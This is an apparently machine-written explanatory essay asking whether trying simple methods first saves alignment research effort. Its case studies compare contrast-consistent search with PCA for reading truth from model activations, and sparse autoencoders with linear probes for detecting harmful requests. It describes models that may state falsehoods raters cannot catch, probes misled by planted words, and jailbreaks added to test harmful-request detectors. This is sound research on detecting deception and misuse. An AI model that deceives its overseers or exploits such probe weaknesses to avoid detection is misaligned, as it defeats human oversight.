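# Does trying the simple thing first save alignment research effort? The evidence

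## What the simple-first norm says and what would count as saving effort

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out when they do not. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model's internal computations reveal that it is stating a falsehood might spend months designing a detection method, testing it on several models and comparing the results. Many people in the field, especially in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), advise trying the simplest method that could work before building anything elaborate. They say this saves time, which is scarce. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that human researcher time still limits progress on fixing failures such as deception.

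Whether the advice saves time is an empirical question. There is little evidence on it, and much of what people cite is about a related but different question.

### The norm as its holders put it

In December 2025, the interpretability team that Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind set out this advice as "method minimalism" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends starting a project with a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and first trying the tools that take the least effort. These include prompting, which changes the text the model receives, and steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal numbers to alter its behaviour. Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off those numbers, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.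 The team suggests spending "a few days" on such attempts, and advises: "Introduce complexity or design new methods only once baselines have failed."

The simple-first norm is a working rule that a team tries the lowest-effort plausible method or comparison before it builds a more elaborate one. A simple check is a single quick experiment of this kind that could show that the elaborate method is unnecessary or does not work.

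The norm is about which methods to try first. Method minimalism, the team wrote, is about "using the simplest thing that works, not about using simple things", and the team would welcome a highly complex method that verifiably did better on an important task. What counts as simple varies between groups. Attribution graphs, for example, are diagrams that trace which internal features led a model to its output, and they normally take a lot of preparation. The team thinks a group that already has the machinery for them should treat them as a standard tool. The same check may therefore take one laboratory an afternoon and another a month.

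Google DeepMind's team says researchers need this rule because they, including the team itself, are biased toward "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. Each layer of complexity also adds another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis in software engineering. It cites psychologists who asked people to improve a design, such as a LEGO tower that had to hold more weight, and found that they systematically overlooked the option of taking something away. The same habit may lead researchers to miss simpler solutions. These arguments make the norm plausible, but they don't show how much time it saves.

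### Activations, probes and baselines in a small example

A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and converts the result back into words. The numbers in the middle are called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed Meta's LLaMA-2 models statements like "The city of Toronto is in Canada" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They recorded the activations at one layer, at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. This gave them a single point for each statement in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they could test whether the points for true statements were separate from the points for false ones.

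A linear probe answers with a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual way to find θ is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of statements already labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark also tried a difference-in-means probe, which takes less computation because it involves no fitting. They averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and used the difference between the two averages as θ.

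Principal component analysis (PCA) also needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The researcher plots the points along the first two directions and inspects the plot.

In a toy example where each activation has only two numbers, two true statements sit at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and two false ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so PCA's leading direction lies along the first number, which separates true from false. If the second number, which might track sentence length, takes the values 10 and −10 instead, its variance rises to 100 and PCA's leading direction lies along it. The true and false statements then have the same projections on that direction. The difference-in-means probe returns the direction (6, 0) in both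 versions because it uses the labels.

In real models, PCA sometimes separates true statements from false ones and sometimes doesn't. Marks and Tegmark saw them separate along the top two components in the larger LLaMA-2 models, using datasets built so that little except truth varied. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports the same clean split for city statements in a newer model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. On open-domain claims, the two clusters collapsed into each other at every layer, because wording and grammar account for most of the variance in longer sentences. PCA can also work on text that doesn't follow a template. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports clear PCA separation on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw false answers, at layers where a linear probe scores about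 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who ran PCA only on the open-domain claims could easily have concluded that the model had no usable representation of truth and dropped the project. If the project would have succeeded, that is a wrong stop and counts against the norm.

Finally, a baseline is the simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* gives much of the reasoning behind early checks, describes baselines as a quick lower bound on the accuracy a project can reach. The same method can be the baseline in one project and the method under test in another. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses the linear probe as the baseline that more elaborate monitoring methods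 must beat. Baselines do not always do well. Marks and Tegmark also tried few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples and then judges a new statement, and found it "a surprisingly weak baseline".

### Three claims that people run together

Defenders of the norm tend to move between three claims that need different evidence:

- The matching claim: simple methods often match elaborate ones.
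- The stopping claim: running the simple method first would have ended the elaborate work.
- The productivity claim: a norm that requires simple checks makes a team more productive.

The matching claim is the easiest to test, since anyone can run both methods and compare the scores. *How Low Can You Go?* cites a case from software engineering in which traditional text-mining methods predicted the effort agile projects would take better than deep learning did, and ran over 100 times faster. But the same simple method can lose, tie or win depending on the model and the measure. On LLaMA-2's 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probe generalised about as well as logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method that looks for a truth direction without labels. On the 7-billion-parameter model it did worse than both. When Marks and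 Tegmark pushed activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model's answers changed, the simple probe did better than the others in seven of eight conditions, often by a wide margin.

The stopping claim is about what researchers would have done, which a tie in a results table does not show. A team whose new method ties with a baseline in the second week may reasonably carry on, because early versions usually improve. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment often tests only a tiny fraction of the ways to implement an idea, "0.1%" in the essay's illustration. The team may also want something from the elaborate method other than a high score. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the Google DeepMind programme, criticizes judging interpretability by downstream metrics. The complaint has some merit, because a method can uncover real structure in a network and still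 do worse than a probe on a classification task. A team that wanted to find such structure would have no reason to stop because of the baseline result.

The productivity claim covers all of a team's projects. An assessment therefore has to include the time spent on checks that found nothing, after which the team built the elaborate method anyway. It also has to include cases where a check led the team to stop when it should have continued, and what people did with the time they saved, since they may have spent it on another dead end.

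Evidence about how often simple methods match elaborate ones does not settle whether trying them first saves effort. Even if simple methods matched in nine comparisons out of ten, the rule would add nothing if researchers already ran baselines in their first week without it. If they matched in only one out of ten, the rule could still save effort if each check took an afternoon and the single match spared a team half a year. The saving depends on how much work the checks take, how long projects run and what researchers would have done anyway, and accuracy tables don't report any of these. The evidence also has a selection problem, because an elaborate method that loses to a trivial one makes a more memorable story than one that beats its baselines.

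The evidence offered for the productivity claim is mostly anecdotal. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges in a footnote that its principles come from "aggregating lessons from many research projects". The team recommends method minimalism together with proxy tasks and two-week limits on open-ended exploration, so those lessons are not about minimalism alone. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on the same change of course, Nanda admits to having learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features. Nanda's remedy is to ask what the technique could do on concrete tasks, which is a lesson about goals at least as much as about trying simple methods first.

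Steinhardt's essay is unusual in giving figures. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting the approach it describes, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. Steinhardt predicts that readers who do not already work this way will at least double their productivity. But this is one person's before-and-after account, and Steinhardt says that "other changes also contributed". The approach is also broader than the simple-first norm. It tells researchers to begin with whatever yields the most information per unit of time, which is sometimes the hardest step of a project.

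Comparing successful teams does not isolate the effect of the norm either. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which Google DeepMind's team regards as unusually successful at exploratory work, finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not especially helpful before that. In one project that Lindsey supervised, on the "Assistant" character that chatbots adopt, the researchers worked for a month or two without a crisp goal until they noticed that the first principal component of their data seemed to capture that character. They were using a simple tool, but in a loose way. The Google DeepMind team attributes the group's success partly to research taste and partly to early access to new frontier models, neither of which concerns the order in which researchers try methods.

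Economists who study laboratories have gone further. In *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs*, Zhuo (2025) treats a laboratory's choices as a bandit problem, in which someone divides effort among options with unknown payoffs, and infers the laboratory's policy from its past decisions. The fitted model can then be used to simulate a different policy. In a version of the study titled *Exploit or Explore?*, simulated laboratories that did not explore produced substantially fewer results and citations. Zhuo acknowledges that these estimates are only as good as the assumed model, and the study is about exploration, not baselines. Still, it compares a policy with its absence over many decisions, and nobody appears to have done this for the simple-first norm in alignment research.

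### Four questions for each case

The remaining evidence is individual cases. How strong a case is as evidence depends on whether the check was available at the time, how much effort it would have taken, what it would have shown, and how much later work it would have prevented.

In hindsight, it is easy to misjudge whether a simple check was available. PCA is an old technique, but running it on a model's activations also requires a suitable dataset and the idea of looking. Marks and Tegmark got their clean pictures from statements they had curated for the purpose. An earlier researcher without such a collection would have had to build one first. The effort a check takes therefore includes preparation, debugging and interpreting ambiguous plots, as well as computing time.

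"What the check would have shown" means the result of a rough first attempt at the time, not the result of a careful version two years later. Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the closing punctuation mark. When they used the last word of the statement instead, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. A hurried researcher could have started with the last word and learned nothing about how the model represents truth.

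The amount of preventable work is the hardest to estimate, and it defines effort saved, which is the person-days a project would have taken without the check minus the person-days it took with it, including those spent on the check. Most accounts don't give the dates needed to estimate it. Steinhardt comes close, recalling months spent on different approaches to one problem that all failed for the same reason, which could have been seen from data available after a couple of weeks. Even then, not all the work after the second week was wasted, since failed approaches can leave behind code, data and a better understanding of the problem.

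## Contrast-consistent search, a truth probe matched by principal components

The case with the fullest public record is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, without labels for the correct answers. They worried that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce falsehoods the raters cannot detect. If the activations mark what is true, a researcher could read the answer there without trusting either the raters or the model's own statements. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's four authors, had also written the essay in favour of early checks.

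### How CCS finds a direction without labels

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false, but CCS doesn't use labels showing which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), normally at the last word.

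These activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose one activation value gets +10 from the word "Yes" or −10 from the word "No", plus another 2 if the text is true or minus 2 if it is false. For "Are cats mammals?", the values for "Yes" and "No" are 12 and −12. For "Is 22+59=237?", where the right answer is "No", they are 8 and −8. The average over the two questions is 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No". Subtracting these averages leaves only the truth signal, which is 2 and −2 for the cat question and −2 and 2 for the arithmetic question.

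This step works only if the correct answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were correct for both questions, the values would be 12 and −12 for each, and subtracting the averages would leave only zeros. Researchers who later tried to replicate CCS found that its accuracy on film reviews fell as they made the labels less balanced. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so the method does need labels, though this is easy to miss.

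CCS then fits a linear probe with an adjustable offset b, so that p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). Training looks for the θ and b that make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of the two texts add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to both texts every time, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the consistency and confidence losses are 0 and 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.8, where both a statement and its negation get a high probability, they are 0.49 and 0.64.

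To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and compares the result with 0.5. A consistent probe that gives high values to false texts has the same loss as one that gives high values to true texts, so the loss can't distinguish them. Burns and colleagues computed test accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one. A probe that was right 40% of the time therefore counted as 60% accurate, and no probe could score below 50%. They described a way to tell the two kinds of probe apart without labels, by asking about two statements joined with "and", but did not use it in the evaluation.

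### The original paper already had the comparison with PCA

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly, and with logistic regression, which served as a ceiling because it uses labels. They calibrated the zero-shot prompting so that the model gave each answer equally often.

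They also tried two simpler label-free methods on the same contrast pairs. Both subtract φ̃(x⁻) from φ̃(x⁺), which gives one difference per question. The PCA version projects these differences onto their top principal component and splits them at zero. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two clumps. Accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts, were as follows:

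| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Bimodal salience search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| PCA | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

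The mean leaves out T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

The original paper therefore included the simple check, run on the same data and in the same conditions. Its introduction also says that one can often find truth directions "by taking the top principal component of a slightly modified representation space". Burns and colleagues presented the result as good news, since it suggested that truth is a prominent feature and fairly easy to find, rather than as a reason to doubt that the consistency loss was needed.

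How closely PCA matches CCS depends on the baseline. PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and bimodal salience search reached 98%. But CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by only 4 points and PCA beat it by 2, so one could argue that the consistency loss doubled the gain over the model's own answers. That 2-point difference is smaller than the 3 to 5 points by which accuracy varied between prompt wordings, though, and the scoring rule that favoured CCS over zero-shot prompting favoured PCA equally. PCA was ahead of CCS on RoBERTa but 19 points behind it on T0.

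CCS was also meant to be reliable when the model's own answers were not. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question, which cut UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In an appendix, two simpler methods had similar results. PCA lost about 2 points and bimodal salience search gained about 3, so most of the robustness came from the contrast pairs that all three methods use.

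### Why PCA behaves like CCS

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance. Emmons had often heard people explain the method by its consistency loss, but had hardly ever heard them mention the pairs. Even the small remaining gap between CCS and PCA might not come from the loss. CCS can adjust its offset b, while the PCA version always splits the data at zero, so a better threshold might help PCA catch up. Emmons advised anyone who wanted to build on the work to start with PCA on the differences. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) largely agreed with Emmons, based on their own experiments at Google DeepMind.

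Some algebra that Emmons credits to Nora Belrose helps to explain the similarity. Let X be the score that some direction gives to the "Yes" text of a pair and Y the score it gives to the "No" text, both after normalisation, so that each has an average of zero. PCA on the differences picks the direction with the largest variance of X − Y, and

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all the pairs. The terms E[X²] and E[Y²] are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is large when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. In the toy example the scores are 2 and −2 for the cat pair and −2 and 2 for the arithmetic pair. The two squared terms come to 4 each, the last term adds 8, and the total is 16. If both texts in each pair had the same score, the total would be zero.

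PCA on contrast pairs therefore favours nearly the same directions as CCS, although nobody designed it to do so. The comparison is weak evidence against consistency as an idea, since PCA also uses consistency. It is better evidence that CCS's special loss and training procedure added little to what contrast pairs and PCA already provided.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one CCS loss at a time, using Llama-2-7B and the five datasets on which CCS worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, which had been the main motivation for the method. The confidence loss pulls the probe toward the top principal components, which helps when truth is one of them.

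PCA does not always match CCS. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, PCA was within one point of the typical CCS run on seven of nine datasets. At the full stop, it dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored 92% or more. The truth signal was still there, but in a lower component. For statements about which country a city is in, the top component was 51% accurate and the next one 97%. A researcher who tried only the top component there could have wrongly given up.

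The accuracy of CCS depends on its random starting point. It ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. PCA gives the same answer every time. Schouten and Bloem later recast CCS as an eigenproblem, a calculation with an exact solution and no random start, which matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable. This improved version came three years after the original paper and is the same general kind of method as PCA.

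### Random probes and planted words

Two later checks were at least as simple as the PCA comparison and revealed different problems. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. Their average accuracy was about 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the scoring rule turns every result below 50% into one above it, and partly because true and false texts can lie so far apart in these activations that many arbitrary directions partly separate them. Roger concluded that 50% was a misleading baseline and that future work should compare methods with random probes.

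Burns replied in the comments and accepted the recommendation. Burns thought the random result added to the evidence that truth directions are prominent, but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. Burns also objected to the description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", pointing out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. The objection is fair because Roger had deliberately chosen datasets on which a probe trained with labels scored at least 90%.

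They also disagreed about what a second experiment meant. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction perpendicular to those already found, and obtained 20 probes with only slightly declining accuracy. He thought identifying the model's "beliefs" among so many candidates might be hard. Burns suspected that most of the 20 probes classified statements the same way and were effectively one feature. Neither the PCA comparison nor the random probe can settle this disagreement, because both measure accuracy against labels that people already have.

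Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of questions, some probe that tracks it has zero CCS loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not, and define a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero, and the confidence loss is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. For example, a probe that reports whether a question contains the letter "z" has a perfect CCS loss, just as a truth probe would. The theorem does not show that training would find such probes, or that a linear probe could express them.

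The researchers added one of two unrelated words, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of film-review prompts and gave them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups, separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. CCS did the same in many of its 50 random starts.

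Readers on the Alignment Forum asked how that was possible, since both texts in a pair end in the same planted word and a plain "banana" signal should cancel when the method compares them. The researchers replied that the model also seems to represent a combined feature, which is on for "Banana" with one answer and for "Shed" with the other. Subtracting the averages does not remove this feature.

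In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave an opinion on each review, and the methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only implied Alice's view, by showing her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers. The simpler methods, PCA and k-means, mostly gave the correct answers, although a plot of the activations split visibly by Alice's opinion, which could have misled them too.

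PCA failed on the planted words, as CCS did, so someone who followed the simple-first norm in 2022, compared the two and chose PCA would have had a simpler tool with the same basic fault. The check that exposed the fault was also quick, but it tested whether the method finds truth at all, while the PCA comparison only tested which method scores higher.

### The work that came after

Much research followed the paper. Farquhar's team said in a forum post that they "spent a lot of time playing with CCS", trying to make it good enough to build a deception detector. They became more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful in alignment strategies. A forum editor who recommended the post knew of "dozens of people" who had wanted to start research in this direction in the previous year or two.

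Some of the projects tried to improve CCS. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023 workshop paper) proposed a new loss function, with tentative evidence that it beat CCS. *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023 workshop paper) addressed CCS's poor performance with models that generate text one word at a time, and added further baselines to work out where CCS was useful. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) grouped similar activations and normalised each group separately, to reduce the influence of distracting features.

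*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package with 17 authors. The paper was submitted to a journal in December 2023 and published in October 2025. The package's default method is an extension of the PCA version, which takes less time to train than CCS. Some researchers still use CCS itself. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether CCS probes on 16 models separate harmful statements from safe ones. It cites the critiques and proposes extra measurements of how consistent the probes are.

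The PCA comparison bears most directly on work that aimed for a better consistency loss. Anyone who knew that PCA achieved 69.2% against 71.2% for contrast-consistent search had reason to expect small gains from a new loss, and larger ones from better contrast pairs or a better way of picking out truth. The 2023 loss-function project is the clearest candidate for work the comparison should have prevented, though it was a workshop paper and probably took only modest effort.

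Other projects started from the comparison with PCA. CCS-Lib's default method exists because PCA worked. The normalisation repair also improves PCA, so it is useful even without the CCS loss. Emmons, Roger and Farquhar's team were investigating why CCS worked and where it failed, and why PCA matched it was among the things they had to explain.

Google DeepMind's attempt at a deception detector is harder to judge. If the team had acted on the PCA result at the beginning, they would presumably have built the detector on PCA and saved some time on CCS's random starts. But they stopped because they discovered that label-free methods find whatever features are most prominent, and PCA would have had the same problem. A planted-word test in the first week could have saved them much more time.

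The comparison also had little effect while it appeared only in the original paper. Many people read the paper, including some who later did follow-up work, yet Emmons still thought it necessary to write a post drawing attention to the paper's own numbers. Looking back on that post, one reader wrote that the loss function "had some mystique", and that the post did the most to reduce their excitement about CCS. A norm requiring researchers to run a simple check would have changed nothing here, because they had already run it but hadn't clearly stated what the result implied.

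### CCS as an example of trying the simplest thing

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history. In a January 2024 review, Chan described CCS as a fairly straightforward idea that Burns and colleagues carried out well. Chan had expected it to fail, and its success was a significant reason Chan became more convinced that researchers should try the simplest thing. Chan argued that someone should try the obvious approach even when it will probably fail, because they may be wrong about its chances and the way it fails can be informative.

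The two readings compare CCS with different alternatives. CCS is more elaborate than PCA because it uses a custom loss, gradient descent and ten random starts. But it is much simpler than the theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, which looked for methods that would work even in the worst case, because it only trains a linear probe on unlabelled activations. A team that followed the simple-first norm in 2022 might well have run CCS as its quick attempt.

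Chan's review calls the paper's presentation somewhat misleading, attributes most of the performance to the contrast pairs, and concludes that plain CCS does not look like a promising way to elicit knowledge. But contrast pairs have been useful beyond CCS. Chan mentions research on activation steering, where the difference between two carefully matched prompts often gives a meaningful direction to add to a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues rejected the claim that CCS discovers knowledge, but they also thought contrastive activations might remain a useful interpretability tool.

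The contrast pairs may be the lasting contribution, and other researchers might have taken longer to find them if the team had seen PCA perform within two points of their loss and decided the project was not novel enough to publish. If the team had instead published the pairs with PCA as the main method, they could have skipped the work on the loss and kept nearly all the value. Trying the simple thing first leads to that better outcome only if researchers treat a successful baseline as a result worth publishing.

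### Label-free elicitation since 2025

Later work has pursued the goal of CCS with a different method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025), which Collin Burns co-authored, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM works on labels instead of a direction in the activations. The model first labels a set of examples. ICM then searches for a version of the labels that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. In the variant for large datasets, the algorithm splits the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, relabels the group it left out, corrects any contradictions and repeats. Finally, it trains the model on the resulting labels.

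Models trained in this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels when checking solutions to maths problems, on TruthfulQA, and when judging which of two answers is more helpful. Researchers at Anthropic also used the method to train a reward model, which scores answers during the training of an assistant. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it outperformed a version trained with human supervision. This is a much stronger result than CCS achieved, because the comparison was with supervised training, not with the model's unaided answers.

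Simple baselines soon caught up with this method too. To find out which parts of ICM mattered, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran several simpler alternatives on the same datasets with similar settings in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). One was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, the researchers add those labels to the prompt as worked examples, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anthropic reports that this often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's and is much less expensive to run. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post announcing ICM, a researcher who had mentored follow-up work reported that techniques like CCS also did roughly as well as a version of ICM built on probes. The mentor had not expected simple methods to work so well there.

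Debate between models, bootstrapping and ICM may score similarly for a common reason, as PCA and CCS did. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, relates all three to a single objective, coherence, which is how likely the model considers its answers to many questions when taken together. If the methods optimize nearly the same objective, we should expect similar scores, and the one that needs the fewest resources is a sensible place to start.

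The prominent-feature problem has also returned. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labelled examples on datasets with a conspicuous feature other than truth. Every method became less accurate. When they asked for labels of sexual explicitness on a collection of online comments, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods mainly label examples by the most prominent feature, much as Chinchilla's probes had tracked "Banana" and "Shed". Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since extended ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

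The two 2026 studies suggest that some researchers in this area now run such checks earlier. Fabien Roger, who made the random-probe comparison in 2023, co-wrote both. The studies tested low-compute alternatives and misleading features within about a year of ICM's publication. For CCS, the PCA comparison came immediately, but the planted-word test came a year later. For ICM, the immediate saving is mainly in compute, since bootstrapping replaces a compute-heavy algorithm. Whether it also saved researchers' time depends on how many would otherwise have built on that algorithm.

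### What the check could have saved

The PCA check was available from the beginning, which is unusual among the cases people cite. PCA uses the same contrast pairs and activations as CCS, so once those exist, it takes only a few more lines of code, with no training or random starts. Building the pairs took most of the ingenuity.

It is less clear what a rough first attempt would have shown, because the result would have depended on the model and the word tested. On most of the models in the original study, PCA would have scored a little below CCS, suggesting that the CCS loss might be worth a couple of points. On T0 alone, PCA would have looked much worse. If the team had tested it at the full stop instead of the answer word, PCA could have looked useless.

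Trying PCA first could most plausibly have prevented the design and tuning of the consistency loss and the later attempts to improve it. Burns and colleagues do not say when they ran PCA or how long they took to develop the loss. The follow-up papers report accuracies, and the closest thing on record to a figure for effort is the Google DeepMind team's phrase "a lot of time". But that time went largely to a problem that PCA would not have revealed, and it produced the planted-word test, which researchers still use in a different form.

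## Sparse autoencoders and the late comparison with linear probes

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA in the same paper that introduced CCS, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared with simpler methods much later. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* popularized SAEs in October 2023, and the first broad tests against simpler methods appeared between late 2024 and March 2025. In between, researchers published at least seven more SAE designs. Two came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which now thinks it should have tested much earlier what SAEs were good for.

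### What researchers optimised in 2024

A language model seems to represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, so a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train SAEs to untangle them. An SAE converts an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses z to build an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

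x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are offsets, and f sets weak responses to zero. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction in activation space. The SAE builds x̂ by multiplying each active feature's direction by the feature's value in z and adding the results. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can name, such as legal terminology.

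Training uses no labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training averages over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the values in z, which penalises using many features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. An SAE with one feature along each axis can rebuild it exactly with the values 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. An SAE with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only that feature, at a value of 5, for a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favours capturing a common pattern with a single feature. Neither term measures whether a person can understand or use a feature.

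Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check SAE features against, so in 2024 researchers mostly compared SAEs on reconstruction error and on L0, the number of features active at once. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0. Researchers also substituted the reconstructed activations into the language model and measured how much worse it predicted text. The Google DeepMind team later wrote that it was unclear how to interpret such numbers. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant for what SAEs could do.

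### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the Google DeepMind team reported testing SAEs on the practical task of detecting when users ask for help with something harmful. They wanted a detector that would also work on kinds of prompts absent from its training data, and thought SAEs might help. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers, including some that happen to correlate with harmful requests in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn these chance correlations.

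The 4,046 training examples combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests for testing safety, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, texts that trick a model into complying, to some harmful prompts. They made others innocuous, for example by asking only for the text's word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocuous rewordings that did not appear in training, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

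Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. All the detectors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

- The dense probe, a linear probe on the full activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.
- The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data.
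- A probe on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the familiar kinds, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

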